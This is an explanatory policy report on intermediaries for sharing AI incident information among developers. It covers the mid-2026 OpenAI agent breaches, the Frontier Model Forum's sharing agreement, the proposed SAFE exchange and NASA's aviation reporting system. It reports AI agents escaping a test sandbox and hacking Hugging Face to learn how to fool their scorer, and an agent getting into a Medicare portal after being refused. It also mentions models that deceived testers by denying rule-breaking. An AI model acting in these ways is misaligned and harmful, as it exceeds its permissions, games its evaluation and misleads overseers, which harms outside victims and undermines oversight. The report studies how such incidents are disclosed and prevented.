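# Trusted intermediaries for sharing AI incident and safety information among developers

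## Why AI developers hold back incident information

AI incident reporting means telling others when an AI system goes wrong, so that they can limit the damage or avoid the same failure. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, or a failure in securing or running it, causes harm or breaks the limits its developer set. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Some developers have an *information duty*, which means that a law, contract or public promise commits them to reporting incidents to others or sharing their safety findings. Much of this reporting and sharing is still optional, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk were voluntary. Proposals for improvement often rely on a trusted *intermediary*, a third party between developers and the people who receive their information.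 Two breaches in mid-2026, both by OpenAI's software agents, show how such information spreads without an intermediary.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could hack. To see their full ability, it had switched off safeguards that its public products carry and run the test in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. The models were working as agents, pursuing a task over many steps without a person directing each one. They escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The harm to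 customers seems to have been small. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and was the first to report it publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. According to Forlini's timeline, an internal OpenAI monitor raised an alert on 19 July, and the company found evidence against its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face that same day, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging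 Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026), and publicly took responsibility on 21 July. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The team did discover it, but about a week after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face had published its disclosure.

So the delay in July came mostly from ignorance, and a duty to report incidents would not have produced an earlier report. A duty to report near misses might have, because OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The company has conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

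OpenAI says it informed law enforcement and other government authorities of the breach, but California, its home state, did not require a report. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. Lawmakers chose the harm limit deliberately. The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that they had narrowed a duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill also covered events with only the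 potential for serious harm.

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief of September 2026, Zaheed Kara treats the case as one sign of wider gaps. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, yet the public learned of the year's incidents from outside researchers, government testers, breached companies and developers that chose to disclose them. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers. Kara wants reporting duties to cover near misses, as well as models still in training, under evaluation or in internal use. He also recommends independent investigation of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and follow-up to check that they fix what failed and share the lessons. To encourage developers to be open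 early, he would pilot a *safe harbour*, a legal rule that protects those who report from specified penalties or lawsuits. He also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which is especially relevant to the July incident because Hugging Face could hardly warn OpenAI about its agents without knowing whose they were.

The investigation that did take place depended on OpenAI's consent. The company invited two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, and gave them around 1,300 agent transcripts. METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI set the window (7 to 13 July in Forlini's account, 26 June to 13 July in Mission Local's), and the researchers agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. Their 91 pages therefore contain much more information about the agents than about the company.

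### The Medicare portal

The Australian breach became public later, although it happened earlier. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after the portal had refused it access. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angry about the delay as well as the breach. He said OpenAI gave no notice until 10 September, according to Jose and Thomas (2026) in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*.

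Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that this 83-day wait had two parts, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past runs that the company began after the Hugging Face incident. Until then, the delay was again a failure to notice. For at least the next 29 days, though, people at OpenAI knew about the incident and the Australian government did not. Sorting through so many runs may explain some of that second delay, but the published correspondence does not show whether it does.

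The government then added to the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Australians learned of the breach on 24 September. Even a developer willing to report an incident can need help reaching the right officials.

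### What a developer loses by reporting

OpenAI's experience in the months after July illustrates the risks of disclosure. Thirteen days after the company took responsibility, 15 US states jointly demanded transparency from it. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), the coalition's leader accused OpenAI of a complete lack of oversight. California sued on 16 November, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The suit gives rival developers a direct example of the legal risk of candour. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

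In the same complaint, California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. No court has tested the allegation, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that the agent successfully attacked anyone. If the figures are correct, the public had heard of about a third of the cases the company admitted to investigators.

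Pressure to keep quiet can also come from inside the company. In May, OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had pressured staff. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, which has some merit because the law required so little.

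The protection of trade secrets is a harder motive to document. A useful incident report describes how a developer trains, tests and monitors its models, which rivals would like to know. Forlini observed that OpenAI's technical report on the events of July was less detailed than Hugging Face's and left out the prompt that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. OpenAI may have omitted the prompt to keep it from competitors or to avoid helping attackers. It did not respond when asked about the prompt.

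Most of the benefit of an incident report goes to others. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their agents got into outside systems, so what one company learns about containing agents is useful to the rest. Suppose two developers, A and B, have each had an incident that the other doesn't know about. A developer that reports its incident loses 3 units through lawsuits, damage to its reputation and lost secrets, and the other developer gains 5 units from the lesson. These numbers are invented, and the argument only requires that the recipient gains more from the lesson than the sender loses by reporting.

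| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: −3, B: 5 |
| **A stays silent** | A: 5, B: −3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Developer A does better by 3 units if it stays silent, whatever developer B does. If B reports, A gets 5 by staying silent and 2 by reporting. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and −3 by reporting. B faces the same choice, so both stay silent and get 0, when each would get 2 if both reported. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could be. Adding more developers increases the loss without changing the choice. With ten developers, one report is worth a total of 45 units to the other nine but still leaves the sender 3 units worse off.

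The table helps explain why OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company, which had opposed an earlier state AI safety bill in 2024, wanted the law to require monitoring of models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. A developer that would lose by acting alone can gain from a rule that also binds its rivals. A less charitable reading is that OpenAI had already borne much of the burden of disclosure, and a wider rule would extend it to competitors that had not.

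The table is too bleak a description of real companies because it assigns no loss to silence. Somebody else may discover the incident, and a developer caught hiding one will probably suffer more than one that reported it. If a developer loses 9 units when exposed and 3 when it reports, reporting is the better choice once the chance of exposure passes one in three. In July the chance must have been well above that, since Hugging Face was already searching its logs. Self-interest alone is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, which the Australian government's systems had not detected. The company had said in July that it would keep notifying the owners of services its models had accessed, and telling the owner of a vulnerable system is an old custom in computer security. Custom and public promises evidently have some influence, though in this case they did not lead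 to a prompt report.

One way to change the payoffs is to reduce what a developer loses by reporting, for instance by hiding its name. Another is to give the lessons only to those who report. Under the second change, a developer that stays silent gets 0 whatever its rival does, so A does better by reporting if it thinks the chance that B will report is above three in five. If anonymity also cuts the loss from reporting from 3 units to 1, the chance only has to be above one in five. Both changes need somebody to hold the reports and control who sees them, and rivals are badly placed to do that for each other.

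### The idea of a neutral third party

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) observed that developers seldom share cases of unexpected AI behaviour because doing so alone puts them at a disadvantage, and it urged companies to share more through collaborative channels. *Filling Gaps in Trustworthy Development of AI* (2021), by Avin and co-authors including Brundage, also addressed the problem. This work led to a proposal for a neutral third party that would collect reports and remove the names before passing them on.

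In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, emphasised reporting to an independent outside organisation, such as a government agency or a professional association. It found that only two groups were actively collecting incidents from the public and that no significant American legislation was in prospect. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also from 2024, proposed safe harbours because developers are reluctant to disclose anything that might increase their legal exposure. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, considered how users and victims, as well as companies, could report to the institutions that oversee AI.

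Anonymity probably helps AI developers less than its proponents hoped. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so any expert who reads a report of an unusual test or failure may be able to tell who sent it. Anonymity also doesn't help when the victim goes public, as in the Hugging Face incident. It is better suited to near misses, because there is no outside victim who could disclose them.

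### Three roles and two kinds of clearinghouse

An intermediary that only passes information on has the lightest task, which is to receive reports, sort them and send them to people who can act. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the aim as getting timely, usable information to the right recipients. OpenAI's email to Services Australia shows why this kind of sharing is worth organising.

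An intermediary vets a developer by checking it before admission and throughout its membership. Vetting is needed because the developer sharing information usually knows far more than the recipients do. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and they want government bodies to be able to verify what companies disclose. An intermediary that vets its members would do some of that checking.

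Guaranteeing a developer's obligations is a much heavier commitment. If the developer fails to deliver what it owes, the intermediary must remedy the failure or pay for it.

People use the word "clearinghouse" for two kinds of institution that differ in what they owe their members. An *information clearinghouse* receives reports and passes them to those who can act, but it isn't responsible for what members send. If a member sends nothing, the others receive nothing from that member, and the clearinghouse owes them nothing. A financial clearing house called a *central counterparty* becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so if a buyer goes bankrupt before paying, the clearing house must pay the seller. It is much less clear whether anything comparable could work for incident reports, because a clearing house can replace missing money from its own funds but can't supply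 facts that only the silent developer knows.

Each kind of arrangement can fail. *Default* means failing to deliver what one owes. A developer defaults if it promises the other members a report within a month but sends it after three, or if it reports on time but leaves out that its monitoring was switched off.

A *run* happens when many members withdraw or stop sharing at once because each expects the others to. For example, five developers might be sending reports to a common body when they hear a rumour that a court will soon open that body's files. Even if all five privately doubt the rumour, each would stop reporting because none wants to be the only company whose failures are on record after the others have stopped.

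*Adverse selection* is the tendency of an arrangement to attract or keep worse risks because members know more about their own risks than its operators do. If an intermediary offers to cover the costs of members' incidents for the same fee from everyone, a careless developer that expects ten incidents a year will find the offer cheap and join, while a careful one that expects a single incident will find it expensive and stay away. The intermediary is then left covering the developers whose incidents are likely to cost it the most.

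## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Six large American AI developers already have something close to an information clearinghouse. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about certain dangers in their most capable models. Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer signed it.

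### What members share

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members share three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that make a model less safe or secure. Examples include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from.
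- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they operate and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or operating autonomously.

The agreement has no separate category for incidents. Under these definitions, OpenAI could have shared what its agents did to Hugging Face as evidence of hacking ability, and perhaps the hole in its test environment as a vulnerability. OpenAI's delay in noticing the incident fits less easily. Hugging Face could not have received a warning through this channel, because the agreement restricted sharing to members.

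Only part of the process for getting information from sender to recipient is public. If a security team at Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that probably works on other companies' models, the team can choose to send it through the Frontier Model Forum's private channel, which is meant to reach the people who build defences at other member companies. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which recipients may use the jailbreak, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting attackers, planning for incidents, and generating training data that fixes a known safety gap. All nine are limited to safety and security, so a recipient may not use the jailbreak simply to improve its product. That limit must be hard to enforce, since making a model more resistant to jailbreaks also makes it easier to sell.

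The Forum describes the exchange as secure and confidential, with protection for intellectual property. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that very few details of the mechanism were public. The Forum's later accounts mainly add the list of permitted uses. In these accounts, the Forum doesn't explain whether its staff check an item before passing it on, whether recipients learn who sent it, or whether every member receives everything.

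### The record so far

Before the agreement, the Forum had alerted researchers at member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. These alerts probably saved the researchers some time, but the information was already public.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, posted in February 2026, reported that members had since shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for *dual-use* prompts (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose) in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms.

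Neither document gives any figures for the sharing, and the Forum has not published how many items members sent, which companies sent them, how quickly they arrived or what anyone fixed as a result. Its description is about equally consistent with one member sending everything to the other five and with all six contributing equally. The claim of concrete improvements may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

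The best-documented use of the channel is to detect *adversarial distillation*, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms of service. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum for this purpose, and OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Sharing this information has a safety benefit, because copies made this way can lack the original's safeguards. The companies also have a commercial reason to share it, because US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

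This example is weak evidence that members would report their own incidents. A company that reports a distillation attempt exposes someone else's misconduct and may get help stopping it, but it would be exposing its own failure if it reported that its agents had escaped.

Public progress on expanding the agreement has been slow. In February the Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). In May it was still working on this and was also exploring ways to share with governments. As of 10 September 2026, its *Publications* page listed no report on a pilot and no title that mentioned the Hugging Face breach.

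The Forum has since made it easier to compare reports of jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a way to rate these jailbreaks. The framework combines scores for how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. A shared scale could help a clearinghouse send out the worst problems first. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

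### Vetting without enforcement

The Forum does some vetting, mainly at admission. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. A model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so it can be a little behind the state of the art. The Forum also asks for evidence of a safety record, according to its *Membership* page. A company must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish guidelines for managing those risks, support outside research, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

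These are real requirements, but the published criteria set no schedule for rechecking members and no procedure for expelling them. A member's fellow members would be best placed to act against it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the board consists of one employee from each of the six companies, most of them in policy or public affairs. Members' fees fund the organisation. OpenAI's breaches in mid-2026 had no visible effect on its standing, and one of its executives was among those who endorsed the jailbreak framework that autumn. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

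The Forum doesn't appear to enforce sharing either. No published term requires a member to send a particular item or to send anything by a particular date, so a member that stays silent doesn't default. If Meta sent nothing for a year, the other five members would have no published remedy. The Forum has not promised to make up for missing information, and with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, it could hardly compensate anyone for a serious loss.

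The Forum defends the voluntary approach. In the May brief, it argued that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report, and it said in slides for a government workshop that month that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". In the brief, it recommends voluntary channels for near misses in particular, whereas Kara favours a duty to report them. The events of 2026 somewhat support Kara's position. OpenAI had a voluntary channel when it detected irregular activity in May, but there is no public sign that it used it to warn the other members.

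### Why competitors want a go-between

Competing companies have a legal reason to be careful about talking directly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Under the *per se* rule, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue.

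Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports and testing each other's models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The risk comes from commercial information shared alongside the safety information, such as prices or release dates. For example, if Google tells OpenAI about a near miss in a model it plans to launch in March, OpenAI may also learn the launch date. An intermediary can delete the date and keep the report away from anyone who sets prices. The Forum's narrow categories and permitted uses probably serve the same purpose.

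An intermediary offers less protection when developers agree to act on what they learn. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause similar work. There is little antitrust risk if each company decides alone to pause, because there is no agreement, but a court could treat a contract to pause as an illegal restriction of output. Having a common auditor run the tests and notify everyone would help only a little, because one company's failed test would still stop another's work. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

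On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Felstead says companies don't violate Section 1 merely by following each other's lead, so the subscribers will probably need evidence that the companies reached an understanding. The lawsuit doesn't concern incident reports, but it may still make company lawyers more nervous about contact between rivals.

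Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

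Felstead supports both legislation and agency guidance. He considers legislation the most durable solution and backs a draft bill, modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, that would exempt exchanges of information about frontier AI risks from antitrust law. Guidance would be quicker, and could take two forms. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or a developer could describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. But neither form stops private parties from suing, so the experts' preferred remedy would not have blocked the subscribers' case.

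It is unclear how much antitrust law deters developers from sharing information. People familiar with the distillation effort told the press that uncertainty about the law was limiting what companies shared. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, asked Congress on its behalf for clearer guidance. Yet Felstead, writing in 2025, knew of no developer that had asked the Justice Department for its view. He suggests that companies may fear an inconclusive answer that invites investigation. Companies may also cite antitrust law to justify withholding information they would rather keep secret.

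### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together directly in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Mint reported that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

In September 2026, Mint relayed a report that the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. Under the proposed terms, each would access the other's models through an API, the connection that lets outside software use a model, and neither would keep the other's data.

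Unlike the Forum's channel, direct testing lets a company look for a rival's problems without waiting for the rival to disclose them. Under a binding contract, OpenAI could also seek a legal remedy if Anthropic refused the promised access.

But access to commercial models would have revealed little about the July breach. OpenAI's rivals would have needed to know about its test environment and monitoring, which an API doesn't expose. Direct agreements also multiply quickly. Six developers would need 15 contracts to all test each other's models, and ten would need 45. With a common intermediary, each developer would need only one agreement.

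## Confidential incident exchanges: the SAFE proposal and NASA's aviation system

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, published a draft proposal for a common intermediary, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE's members would have to report their incidents, a stricter rule than the Frontier Model Forum's. The chipmaker Nvidia had launched the alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach of Hugging Face. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

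SAFE would be a clearinghouse that collects confidential reports, looks for failures that recur across companies and recommends ways to prevent them. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have a duty to share information. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) emphasizes learning rather than blame or enforcement, and it mentions no penalty for a member that fails to report.

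### What members would report, and when

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), three kinds of event would trigger a report. The first is an AI system getting into or exploiting someone else's system without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face and Medicare. The second is a breach of confidential information. The third is an AI system continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised.

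Members would also report some near misses. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, expects these to be the most valuable reports. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, he says that nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through, although other companies running similar agents would want to know about them. He also thinks the existing system for disclosing software flaws is poorly suited to agents. An ordinary flaw gets an identifying number and a patch, but an agent that finds and uses access it should not have had may leave nothing to patch.

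The three triggers mostly concern harm to outsiders. Brandon James Allen of the security company Mitiga argues in *SAFE Explained* that this is too narrow because most AI activity takes place inside a company's own systems. For example, an agent that wiped its own company's database might not set off any of the three triggers.

"Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," according to the draft, and a mistaken belief that the environment was simulated doesn't remove the duty to report either. Four days before the draft appeared, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The rule seems sensible, because victims need a warning whatever the attacker believed, and establishing what an agent or its developers intended could take much longer than the draft allows for a first report.

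The draft sets four main deadlines. The table applies them to OpenAI's Medicare breach, assuming they would have run from 12 August, by which time the company's security team had recorded the incident.

| Deadline | What the member does | Latest date for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisation | Soon after 12 August |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential report | 18 August |
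| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 11 September |
| 90 days | Reports on its fixes | 10 November |

OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, and the public learned of the breach on 24 September. The draft's timetable would have brought the warning forward by several weeks and the public account by about two weeks. It would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the breach, which made up most of the delay.

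Members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The 30-day deadline is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", so a company that expects a lawsuit can nearly always cite a legal reason for delay.

### Evidence that could end up in court

SAFE members would have to keep detailed records of each incident. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), these could include prompts, logs, the agent's use of software tools, the model and safeguard versions, the credentials the agent used, any human approvals and a complete timeline. Reviewers would also ask whether a supplier, such as a cloud or testing company, had undermined a control the developer relied on.

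SAFE would then use the reviews to make general recommendations. For example, after an agent had accidentally reached a real system, SAFE might advise developers to block all outgoing network connections except those on an approved list, have an independent party check that the test environment is isolated, and automatically stop an agent when its permissions are unclear. Other companies could apply this advice without knowing whose agent was involved.

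But SAFE has no safe harbour. *flight recorders without immunity*, in the newsletter TinyFish, warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member keeps for the exchange, and quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". California's suit against OpenAI draws on the company's own disclosures, which shows that this concern is realistic.

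Reporting a serious breach to SAFE probably adds little legal risk, because American courts already expect a company that foresees a lawsuit to preserve relevant evidence, and the victim will usually know that something happened. A near miss has no victim to sue, and often nobody outside the company knows about it. A developer that documents one for SAFE creates a record that might otherwise not exist, and a court could later treat it as proof that the developer knew of a danger. The draft's lack of legal protection is therefore most likely to deter reports of near misses, which Krell values most.

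To overcome these fears, the alliance is relying on the custom of sharing threat information in cybersecurity. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share, but he spoke a week after the draft came out, when no member had yet had to report anything. The custom also has limits, since sharing through the US government's own exchange for cyber threats collapsed in the early 2020s.

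Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, distinguishes a disclosure regime from a learning regime. He argues that a legal deadline, such as the US securities regulator's four-day rule, encourages companies to share as little as they can, and that SAFE can work only if engineers rather than lawyers shape the reports. The draft combines the two regimes. A member would write a candid report for the exchange and then publish an account of the same event within weeks, and its lawyers would surely want to read both.

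### Who could join and who would be in charge

SAFE would have a much broader membership than the Frontier Model Forum. The draft invites AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud and testing providers, independent security researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and government and standards organisations. Government agencies would be observers without control. Hugging Face could have received a warning through SAFE but not through the Forum.

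The alliance behind the draft has more than 120 members, including Amazon and Microsoft, which also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But some of the developers with the most relevant experience are missing. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were still outside the alliance in October. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed in July that their models attacked real targets during tests. When asked about OpenAI's absence, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford replied that the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of hundreds of applicants, but he did not say that OpenAI was one of them.

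The exchange could still receive reports about models from developers that haven't joined. Visa and Capital One belong to the alliance, and a bank that runs an agent on one of OpenAI's models could report what the agent did. But the bank would know nothing about OpenAI's internal tests, where the Hugging Face breach began.

Who controls the exchange matters because members would give it their most embarrassing records. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it troubling that a single company largely directed the alliance. On 2 September, Nvidia moved the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The draft also recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control SAFE's findings.

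The move helps, but Nvidia still has a large interest in what the alliance does. Weatherford said Nvidia started the alliance partly to get ahead of the debate in Washington over new AI laws. Nvidia is also expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, and the purchase would give two of the five lead drafters the same owner. Even with a neutral host, SAFE would need rules on who can read the raw reports.

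SAFE seems to have remained a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments in early September. The alliance's members have since released other work, including a set of tools in December for assessing AI models' risks, but the alliance does not appear to have adopted the draft or opened the exchange.

### Why pilots report to NASA

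SAFE's sponsors say they modelled it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. The ASRS grew out of a failure to share information about a near miss. On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost done the same on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

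The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect such reports itself through a programme it started in 1975. It offered reporters limited immunity, but many pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which knew aviation well and had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports.

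This arrangement separates the people who study a mistake from the people who can penalise it. According to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, NASA receives the reports, analyses them, removes the identities and publishes its findings. The FAA sits on a committee that advises NASA, alongside representatives of the aviation community and the Defense Department, so it can influence the system without learning who made which mistake.

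Anyone involved in a flight can file a report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, reporters include pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, maintenance technicians and drone crews. A safety analyst, often a retired pilot, controller or mechanic, reads each report and deletes anything that could identify the reporter while keeping the details that matter for safety. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and returns it, so the reporter has proof of filing and NASA no longer has the name.

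NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. When reports point to a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to deal with it. If several pilots misread the same sign at an airport, for example, NASA can alert the airport's operator. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, and the number of alerts doesn't show how many hazards the recipients fixed. Still, pilots probably wouldn't keep sending so many reports if they thought the reports would be used against them.

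### What a pilot's report protects against

Pilots get two protections besides anonymity. A federal regulation, section 91.25, bars the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in disciplinary action. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from someone else, such as a controller, it can investigate, but it will waive the penalty if the pilot meets the conditions NASA lists: the violation must have been inadvertent, the pilot must not have been found guilty of another violation in the previous five years, and the report must have reached NASA within 10 days. The waiver also excludes events that cast doubt on the pilot's competence.

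The waiver gives pilots less than full immunity. The law firm Shackelford notes in *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction* that the FAA can still put a finding of violation on a pilot's record. The firm also describes a case in which the waiver did not apply because the pilot's conduct, though not deliberate, did not count as inadvertent.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection. NASA forwards them to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name attached.

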